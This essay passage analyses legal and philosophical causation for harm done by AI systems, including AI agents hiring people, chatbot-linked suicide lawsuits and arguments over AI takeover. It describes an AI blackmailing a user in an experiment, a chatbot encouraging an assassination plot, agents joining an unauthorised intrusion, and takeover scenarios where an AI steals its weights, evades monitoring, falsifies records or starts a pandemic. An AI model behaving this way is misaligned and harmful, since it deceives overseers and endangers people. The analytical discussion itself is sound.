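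None of these disclosures, the latest from September 2026, reports that an agent injured anyone or physically damaged equipment, and no case of either had been publicly confirmed by 7 October. An explosion at a factory would probably have attracted attention, but harm from a disrupted service is much easier to miss. The Medicare deaths, for example, came to light only when researchers compared hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, years after some of the attacks. If an agent disrupted a hospital's computers for a week, it might also take years to find out whether anyone had died as a result.

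## Physical harm through people

A program can also injure someone by getting a person to act. Suppose one of the hospital's old wards has manual oxygen valves, and the program messages a porter asking him to close the one at bed 9. He closes it and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the program had not sent the message, so the message passes the but-for test. But the porter could have refused or asked a nurse first, and many people would say the death was his doing and not the program's.

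### Free choices as intervening acts

Lawyers would ask whether the porter's decision was an intervening act. Hart and Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second means to exploit the situation the first created and is not working with him.

The standard English illustration is *R v Kennedy*. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on a New Zealand law blog, quotes the agreed facts. In 1996 Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in October 2007. Lord Bingham reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so Kennedy did not cause Bosque to take the drug.

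The House of Lords also overruled *R v Rogers*, an earlier case in which the defendant had held a belt round a man's arm while the man injected himself. Although Rogers was touching the victim at the time, in law he did not cause the death. Physical presence therefore matters as little in this part of the law as it did in the theories of causation.

Lord Bingham relied on a 1989 article by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. Williams said that if I urge you to do something, I may make it much more likely that you will, but I do not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. He did not deny that psychologists can study the causes of behaviour. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, reports that Williams said the doctrine was not "a scientific theory about the universe" and accepted that judges could consider such influences when passing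 sentence. He thought the law needed the doctrine to distinguish people who commit crimes from their accomplices. If people who encourage a crime also caused it, they would be guilty of committing it themselves, and the law would have had no reason to develop a separate category for accomplices.

In the legal finding that Kennedy did not cause the death, "cause" therefore has a narrow sense that already includes a judgment about who should answer for it. In the ordinary sense, he was one of the causes because he prepared the dose. Likewise, if the porter chose freely, that may settle who is to blame, but the oxygen program's message is still one of the causes of the death.

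### Ignorance, deception, pressure and incapacity

Lord Bingham said the rule does not apply to people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, or to people who act under duress, out of necessity, or because of deception or a mistake. With small changes to the porter's story, most of these exceptions would apply.

If the bed records are out of date and the program sends a message that bed 9 is empty, the porter acts freely but is not informed, so his act does not displace the message as a cause of the harm. The result is the same if the program has the correct record and sends a false message, because the porter is equally ignorant. The deception may affect how we judge the program, if programs can be judged at all.

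Pressure is a matter of degree. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. If the oxygen program threatened the porter like this, he would know what he was doing but would hardly be doing it freely. English criminal law excuses people for duress only if they were threatened with death or serious injury, so he might well have no defence. Less pressure is enough to fail Williams's test for an intervening act, which requires that the later person not be acting under intimidation or other pressure from the earlier one. The threat could therefore be a legal cause of the death even if the porter was also guilty.

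The message is also still the cause of the harm if the porter is really another patient, confused and wearing a uniform, because he cannot make a responsible decision. But if the porter is a competent adult who knows that the patient needs the oxygen, and he closes the valve because the program has convinced him that the reserve matters more, the choice is his and the program has only persuaded him.

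The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) draws a similar line. We naturally say that people who coerce or deceive others cause them to act, but we do not say this of people who advise or encourage, whose influence is only analogous to a cause. Applied to software, this distinction has the odd consequence that a program that deceives people is more clearly a cause of what they do than one that persuades them with true statements, even if the second is far more effective.

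*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts do not really follow Hart and Honoré's formula. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots back and kills the hostage, courts hold that the gunman caused the death, although the officer fired deliberately and knew the hostage was there. In *R v Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons. Her refusal was carefully considered, but the court held that her attacker had caused her death. And in *Kennedy*, the court treated as free the choice of a drug user who wanted his next dose, which philosophers treat as a typical example of an unfree choice.

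The recent case of *R v Field* is closest to what people fear from manipulative software. Field convinced a man of his affection, knowing that the man had named him in his will. For months he secretly drugged the man to make him think he was losing his mind. Then, intending to kill him, Field encouraged him to drink a large amount of whisky, and the man died. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the man's decision to drink was uninformed because he did not know what Field intended. *Novus Actus and Beyond* accepts that Field was responsible but objects to this reasoning, since the man knew he was drinking whisky.

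The article's preferred account comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to stop whatever prompted it from counting as a cause of what follows. Feinberg compares the prompt to the pull on a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, most of the explanation lies in the person who reacted, but if only an extreme pull would have moved him, more of it lies with whoever applied it. Someone who knowingly exploits another's weakness, however, cannot use the fact that a slight pull was enough as an excuse. On this account, Field's months of manipulation made him responsible for the man's drinking.

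Feinberg's account also fits the hospital case better than the formula does. Porters follow the program's messages all day, and the hospital would hardly function if they questioned each one. It is therefore highly expectable that a porter will follow a message to close a valve, even if he has enough information to realise that he shouldn't. The account's disadvantage is that expectability comes in degrees, so nobody can say in advance exactly when an earlier contributor stops being responsible.

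Feinberg also gives weight to intention, and courts say that intended consequences are never too remote. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that someone who intends a forbidden result already has every reason not to act, however unlikely the result is. If a program has no intentions, this reasoning cannot apply to it, and its share in what people do must depend on how strong and foreseeable its influence was.

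### Errands for an AI agent

Krook's paper is about AI agents that hire people through online platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. Once a user has supplied payment details, an agent can advertise a job, answer the worker's questions and pay for the result. The worker, whom Krook calls a tasker, can do things the software cannot, such as drive a car, carry a box or tell whether food smells bad. Krook argues that earlier research was wrong to assume agents would need advanced robots to do physical work.

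Krook is mainly worried about jobs that look harmless on their own. One person might collect a parcel and another might photograph a shop front, without either knowing that the errands belong to the same plan. If the plan is criminal, the law may regard both workers as innocent agents, people whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. Krook quotes Williams's comment that the law treats such a person "as a puppet", so whoever directs them counts as the perpetrator, not merely an accomplice.

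His main example is the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing about the poison, she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was not. Hart and Honoré's formula gives the same result, because her act was not informed and so did not displace his.

An AI agent could be in Saunders's position, with an unwitting worker in his wife's. The agent's instruction would still be a cause of any resulting harm, even though the worker carried it out. If a person had told the agent to commit the crime, that person would be responsible. If no person intended the crime, responsibility would stop at the software, and nobody could be convicted because the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind.

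Krook introduces three scenarios. In the first, a user gives a lawful instruction and the agent commits a crime to carry it out. In the second, nobody can identify the user or discover what they wanted. In the third, a team of agents passes instructions down to other agents, which hire workers who each see only a small part of the plan. He later adds two more scenarios, one in which the user wants the crime and one in which a group of users act together. The table gives his view of who would be criminally liable under present UK law, which is never the agent itself.

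| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| User who wants the crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |

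The worker's knowledge matters because an accomplice must at least know "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence", as an English judge put it in *Johnson v Youden*. Someone who merely photographs a shop front does not know them. But if a worker suspects the truth and avoids asking, Krook thinks this wilful ignorance may count as a guilty state of mind.

The five scenarios contain 20 possible defendants, including the agent in each. Krook finds that only one is clearly liable, ten might be, and nine are not, and he presents this as evidence of a responsibility gap. The count exaggerates the gap, partly because five of the nine are the agent itself, which Krook does not think the law should punish anyway. Nor is it unjust for one party to escape liability if another is guilty. A gap exists only if *everyone* in a scenario escapes, which is most likely in the first scenario,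 when the agent exceeds its instructions and the workers know nothing. The unknown user is a different problem, because that user may be as guilty as anyone who hires a criminal, but the police cannot find them.

It is also harder to convict a user whose agent goes too far than Krook suggests. Citing *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), he says that a user who asks for one crime is liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. The earlier poisoned apple case also suggests that liability is narrower. Archer advised Saunders to poison his wife, but he was not an accomplice to the child's murder because he had not advised that killing.

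If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and then uses it to commit a crime, the developer may also argue that the user's free choice was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. Krook would accept this defence only if the trick was sophisticated, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. This seems right, because it is hard to call a user's act intervening if the safeguards were meant to prevent it.

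### What RentAHuman shows

Krook cites RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise jobs for people, as evidence that agents can hire humans. Agents can post jobs directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. The jobs include taking photographs, attending meetings, reviewing a restaurant and tasting a food product. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 and hand him a cold Pepsi.

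The site shows that someone can build such a service, and that an agent without a robot can offer a stranger money for a physical errand. This refutes the claim that software can't affect the world outside the computer until better machines exist.

The advertisements show much less about what agents actually get done, because Krook does not report how many people have done the work or been paid. He says that it is unclear how the platform operates and is funded, that some users have called it a scam, and that people post some of the material as a joke. The Pepsi was also presumably the user's idea. An agent that hired someone for a purpose its user had never given it would be better evidence for Krook's fear, but the advertisements he describes do not include such a case.

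He nevertheless concludes that relatively simple agents can now commit physical crimes through the people they hire. The law of innocent agents explains how such a crime would work, and nothing technical seems to prevent it. But he gives no example of one, so the claim is a forecast based on what the parts can do separately. A plan could also fail because a worker asks what the job is for, notices that something is wrong or doesn't turn up, and this risk grows with the number of workers needed.

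### A chatbot's encouragement in the Chail case

Software can also influence people without hiring or deceiving them. Jaswant Singh Chail created an AI companion named Sarai on the app Replika. In December 2021 he told it that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. He said he believed his purpose was to kill the Queen, and it called this "very wise". When he doubted that he could get in, it told him that he could. He was carrying a crossbow when guards arrested him in the royal grounds, before he had hurt anyone. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

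According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail committed the crime. This fits with Williams, who allowed that a judge may consider what influenced an offender when deciding the sentence without treating the influence as the cause of the crime. The finding leaves open whether Chail would have committed the crime without the chatbot. Krook describes him as mentally ill and already intent on an assassination when he told Sarai about it.

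The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why such doubts are often impossible to resolve. A person may have many reasons for a decision, and we may know only that together they were enough. We cannot always tell whether he would have decided differently without one of them. The but-for test therefore works less well for encouragement than for a closed valve, where an engineer can rerun the night's events with a different command.

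An accomplice does not have to pass that test. Krook cites *R v Giannetto*, in which the court said that if a man tells a husband he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband replies "oh goody", that is enough encouragement. Krook concludes that a human who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accomplice.

This is plausible only if the person meant the words, because an accomplice must intend to encourage the crime. A friend who thought the whole conversation was a game would not have intended that. Replika's software was designed to be an agreeable companion, and its replies to Chail look like the same agreeableness applied to a plan to kill the Queen, so they are poor evidence that anything in the program intended her death. The replies encouraged Chail whether or not the program intended them to.

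### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations

Nobody died in Chail's case, but in the United States several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots. The two best-known suits concern teenagers. Carro and Lagnado report that both had formed intense, dependent relationships with the chatbots and had told them about their suicidal thoughts.

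Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI that played a character from a television series. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem like real people and to keep children attached to them, had failed to warn parents, and had no adequate safeguard for a child in danger.

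In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling assumed that the alleged facts were true, as is standard that early in a lawsuit, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the court will not decide that question in her case.

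Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model's release at the expense of safety. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply to the court, it said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT's responses had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. No court appears to have ruled on causation by October 2026.

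Both suits are against companies, so no court has to decide whether a chatbot is an agent. The companies' natural defence is that suicide is an intervening act. American courts have traditionally accepted this argument but make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide or where its wrongdoing brought on a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Lord Bingham's exceptions in *Kennedy* for the young and the vulnerable would also help the families if an American court took the same approach, because a rule about fully informed and responsible adults would be hard to apply to a distressed child of 14. The defence is stronger in some of the later suits against OpenAI, which concern adults.

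An English case shows how unpredictable decisions about causation can be, even when the defendant's wrongdoing is extreme. In *R v Wallace*, a woman attacked her former partner with acid, leaving him with severe, permanent injuries. Many months later he chose euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could still find that she had caused his death, and should consider whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes this as one of the clearest possible cases of an unbroken chain of causation, because he acted only under the strongest imaginable pressure. The jury nevertheless acquitted her of murder and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm.

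On Feinberg's account, a company would point to everything else in a young person's life that might explain his death, and the family would reply that the company had knowingly exposed a vulnerable child to a harmful influence. Investigators can read in the chat records what he wrote and how the program answered, which is more than they usually know about private conversations, but they cannot learn from the records what he would have done if he had never used the program.

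The families also make two causal claims. The first is that the chatbot's words encouraged the suicide, and the second is that a better-designed product would have ended the conversation or alerted someone who could help. The second claim concerns an omission, so it depends on whether the company had a duty to intervene, as a nurse does when an oxygen alarm sounds. A court could accept it without finding that the chatbot had persuaded anyone to do anything.

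### How people assign causation between humans and AI

Juries decide many questions of causation, and Hart and Honoré thought the law's principles for answering them came from common sense. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue that their two main principles, abnormality and choice, have good empirical support. Carro and Lagnado's March 2026 experiments test how far people apply similar principles when one of the parties is an AI system.

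About 690 people took part in the five studies, and all of them read versions of the bank-hacking story. The second study included an AI that followed an order to hack, one that chose hacking as a way to make money for the user, and one that developed its own aim of acquiring money and power. In the third study, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, so this study is the most relevant to harm that software does through people.

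The table gives average ratings out of 100. The effect size for blame is the gap between the two blame ratings divided by how much that gap varied among participants. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Story | Causation: human | Causation: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI | Effect size for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
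| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses the aim and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

The last two rows fit Hart and Honoré well. When a human chose to commit the crime, participants regarded that person as the main cause and gave low ratings to the AI, which had only asked for money. The second and third rows also fit if people regard an AI's choice as deliberate, much as they would a person's. The law does not do this, since the later act in Hart and Honoré's formula is a *person's*. In the first row the AI acted last, but participants gave the human the higher ratings, as a court would if the AI were an innocent agent.

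However, an AI that ordered a person to hack scored 56 for causation, even though the person was free to refuse. The participants treated causation as a matter of degree, which is closer to Feinberg's view than to the rule in *Kennedy*, under which an earlier contributor either causes the later act or does not.

Participants' ratings also depended on more than the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado asked them how likely the losses would have been without each party. When one party ordered the hacking and the other did it, the answers were about the same for both, yet participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role. The same order to hack was rated 82 for causation when a human gave it and 56 when an AI did. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little autonomy. A human is freer to depart from instructions, so one who complies seems to share the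 intention behind the crime.

The stories in which one party chose to hack are harder to interpret because that party acted last, broke the law and intended the harm, while the other had made an innocent request. Any of these differences might explain the ratings. When participants in the first study explained their answers, 26 percent mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 percent autonomy and 18 percent the breaking of a norm. This suggests that intention mattered, but people's explanations don't always reflect what influenced them.

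In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause, even when a malicious user had ordered the hacking. If jurors reason the same way, a company may struggle to persuade them that a user's crime was an intervening act.

The people in all these stories knew what they were doing. None of the stories involved a worker who ran a harmless errand without knowing its purpose, or a distressed teenager whom a chatbot encouraged. If Hart and Honoré's principles hold, participants would rate the AI as more of a cause in both cases, because the person's act would be less informed or less free.

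## How much harm a system could do without robots

The software in the cases so far hurt a few patients at a time or, in the Medicare study, probably caused several dozen deaths over several years. Some writers on AI fear that a future system without a body could kill millions of people, or everyone. *Memetic Judo #2*, a guide to answering people who find this absurd, describes the common objection that a system confined to the internet has few ways to affect the real world and would be unlikely to turn against people while it depends on them to maintain its servers.

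The objection treats three separate claims as one: that a system without a body can injure someone, that it could do harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic, and that it could keep running without any human labour. The radiation overdoses in Tyler show that software can injure people, but they are weak evidence about larger harms and no evidence about whether software could run without human labour. A system could cause large-scale harm while still depending on that labour. A disease could kill millions even if the system that arranged its release lost power a week later.

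A system's need for maintenance gives it a reason not to want to kill the people who maintain it, but only if it cares about its own survival. The need doesn't show that the system would be unable to kill them.

### Assistants, money and hacked machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI better than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if built with present methods. On the book's companion web page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they say that an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. An AI on the internet could also do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. It could take over robots, though they suspect that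 companies will put AI in charge of fleets of robots anyway.

Most of these methods already work on a small scale. Agents can advertise errands for people to run, and Stuxnet broke centrifuges using the plant's own motors. Yudkowsky and Soares write that language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and that another model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. But getting people to a parade is fairly easy, and none of these examples involves a crowd doing something dangerous or criminal.

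In their account, the harm becomes much larger when a system can use biology. They think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and no robots. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is monitoring it, gets access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable later makes itself more intelligent and invents microscopic self-copying factories, which make human workers unnecessary.

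Diseases and malicious software spread by themselves, so an attack that uses them needs few people. Conquering and running a country takes a great many people, so arguments about how hard it would be for an AI to raise an army don't automatically apply to a pandemic.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. Using an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He says we would worry about a huge and growing number of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, even though they could not touch us.

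The comparison makes it easier to take software seriously as an opponent, but unlike people on another planet, the copies would be running on computers owned by people on Earth, who could turn them off. Karnofsky replies that the copies might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or falsify a company's records so that they seemed to be doing their normal work. He admits that this part of his argument is speculative.

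### The dictator's army

*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with a reply to people who think an AI would need a body to change the world much. A dictator cannot invade a country on his own either, so by the same reasoning he could not change the world much.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that large-scale harm takes physical strength, but it does not explain how an AI would gain a dictator's power. A dictator gives orders to an army, a police force and a tax office that already obey him. Each soldier obeys partly because he expects the others to obey, and to punish him if he doesn't. The soldiers would probably ignore the same order if a program emailed it to them. The crime boss has a similar advantage, since he usually built his organisation before he went to prison, and its members know that someone outside will enforce his orders.

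Dictators gain followers largely by talking, bargaining and making threats, which an AI could also do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI would do these things well. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he says that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and can meet face to face, whereas an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone. The demand for GPT-4o's return is evidence against this, because its users had become attached to it without meeting anyone. But users who would sign a petition for a chatbot might not be willing to commit a crime for it.

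The analogy works better where people already follow instructions from software. In another discussion on Understanding AI, one of Lee's readers points out that Amazon warehouse workers pack whatever the system assigns them, and that drivers follow routes from Google Maps. These people are much like the hospital's porters. They feel no loyalty to the software and follow it because it is usually right. A hostile AI that took control of such a system would not have to persuade anybody.

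Lee answers that he can't see how anything could get from traffic jams and swarms of toy drones to taking over the world. This seems right about warehouses and maps, but an AI that issued an army's orders would be in a position much closer to a dictator's. Lee accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us, so he thinks we should not let it control weapons and other key infrastructure.

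### Permits, experiments and rivals

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees that its makers could not make it behave predictably. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to power over the physical world. Enrico Fermi helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but neither gained much political power. Lee argues that Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept that power because governments controlled the resources that made the scientists' ideas useful. However, Fermi and Turing were not trying to seize power, which weakens the example.

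Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting when they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. A superintelligence is then powerful by definition, and we would still need a separate argument that a machine that understood everything could also steer the world.

In Lee's most detailed argument, an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers tries to build an army of robots. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would have to build a port first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. It could perhaps run small secret workshops around the world, but these could not produce the heavy equipment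 that a global war requires.

This is a convincing argument against the possibility of a secret robot army. It is less convincing for a pandemic, which doesn't require large factories, and it doesn't apply if a government has openly asked an AI to build its weapons.

The sceptics' main argument about biology is that experiments are slow. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn how to design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things are too complex for any intelligence to predict, so a superintelligence would have to test its designs, and many would fail. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution in their own book, where they say that no amount of cleverness would let anyone predict the peacock's tail.

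According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would learn far more than we do from existing data, run better simulations, and design things with enough margin for error to work despite its uncertainty. They add that it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could save a lot of time, but he doubts that it would make microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people.

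Lee had a similar argument with a reader about rockets. He said a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it, because every simulation simplifies and only a test shows whether the simplifications were safe. The reader replied that engineers put up skyscrapers of new designs without building prototypes first. They can do this because they have long experience with steel and concrete. A plan therefore needs more testing the further it goes beyond what people already know. Self-copying factories would presumably need a lot of testing, but an AI whose only goal was to do damage could choose a plan that needed less.

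Lee also expects people to have help from AI. Someone playing chess against a computer can follow the advice of a copy of the same program. He therefore asks whether the best AI would be much more capable than humans advised by the second-best. Karnofsky thinks this help would not protect people if the AIs cooperated with one another. The Hugging Face intrusion gives him some support, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had authorised. But they were all OpenAI's agents in the same test. For Karnofsky to be right, rival companies' systems would have to cooperate against all their users.

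The same incident supports one of Kraus's criticisms of the book. In the story, intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks always blame human hackers. By the end of August, investigators of the real intrusion had identified the AI agents and described what they did.

### Machines that need nobody

Cotra, who works at METR, is interested in when AI could do without people. In a January 2026 post, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the systems would have to use robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their computers. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. She says AI clearly can't do this yet.

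She chose this milestone because AIs that killed every human before reaching it would also destroy themselves. She also thinks AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work. Their dependence on human labour therefore gives us little protection against harm short of extinction.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee says twenty years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him, and he puts the chance of it happening by then below 10 percent. His median guess is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

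Lee thinks somebody would first have to build a robot with something like a human hand. Robots can already walk and dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them, which takes a good sense of touch and precise control of force. The robot would also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once a good prototype existed, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion robots needed to replace people.

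His pessimism comes from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots working well at George Mason University and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough the hardware needed.

Cotra replies that factories are already making thousands of humanoid robots. These are not very useful yet, and she suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do, as was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make the existing designs useful, and we could extrapolate from the growth in production.

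Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of robots needed. Suppose that factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year, double their output every year, and make robots that never wear out. After n years the total is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

After ten years this comes to about 10.2 million robots. That might be enough for Cotra's forecast, since she speaks of needing millions of bodies, but it is far below Lee's 100 million, which the total would not pass until the fourteenth year. How long the robots last matters just as much. Output in the tenth year would be about 5.1 million, but if each robot lasted a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any one time.

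The robots would also need to know what to do. Lee thinks it might take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work long before then, since a shortage of chips is holding them back and automation would be profitable. If they don't, she thinks capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

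Lee's argument is stronger for complete self-sufficiency than for near self-sufficiency. He expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire people for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Those people would be spread across the world, since a mine in Chile that needed a worker would need one on site. A single missing input could stop the whole system, so the date of complete self-sufficiency depends on whichever part takes longest to automate. However, Lee's delivery robots were a low-margin business, so they are a poor guide to how quickly firms will automate chip factories, where the profits could be enormous.

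Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason to expect slow growth. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would be no faster and we would have no more energy. Most of our machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the highest efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most a couple of times. This limits how fast an economy of machines could expand, but it does little to limit destruction, which often takes very little energy.

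Lee and Cotra can both imagine a halfway stage in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, and Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on about that many. The number matters because an AI could hardly coerce tens of millions of people in secret, but it might manage to coerce or recruit a few hundred.

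Cotra also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots. Very capable systems could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### Observations that would move either side

Lee and Cotra would both watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and what they cost to make and repair. Lee says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots had bad hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but factories still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people will remain necessary.

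Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work. She would like someone to map everything that today's AI depends on, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it needs each year. If she is right, that number should start to fall within a few years. She would expect robots later if their control software stopped improving, and she would like to know whether anyone could build a really good robotic hand for $100 million.

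None of this would tell us much about whether an AI could start a pandemic with two assistants. We would learn more from how many rounds of laboratory work AI systems need to get a new biological design to work. If their designs regularly worked at the first attempt, Lee's argument from slow experiments would be much weaker. If much more capable systems still needed about as many attempts as human scientists do, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why a superintelligence would need so few.

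## Who answers when a machine does harm

Most of the philosophers discussed so far would not blame the hospital's language-model agent for the death of the patient in bed 14. If they are right, either someone who built the agent, sold it or put it in charge of the valves is to blame, or nobody is. Some philosophers think that often nobody will be to blame when a machine that learns does harm.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

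Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its usual name. He starts from the way we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the person operating it is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame passes to the maker. Matthias thinks the manual matters because it tells the operator what the machine will do and so gives her control over it. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

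1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they are in use, so nobody can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore neither the maker nor the operator is fairly responsible for everything such a machine does.
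4. We cannot give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do their work.
5. Therefore we face a growing number of harms for which nobody is fairly responsible, and we must find a way to deal with them in morality and law.

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect every line, so she is responsible for the errors. What a neural network has learned is spread across a large table of numbers, and she can only test it from outside. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while people use it is even harder to check, because what it has learned keeps changing. Such a system also has to make mistakes in order to learn.

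One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower and leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this delay. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, runs into a small child and injures him.

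The second premise only partly fits today's language models, because their parameters typically stay fixed while people use them. It fits their training better, because agents often learn by trial and error during training.

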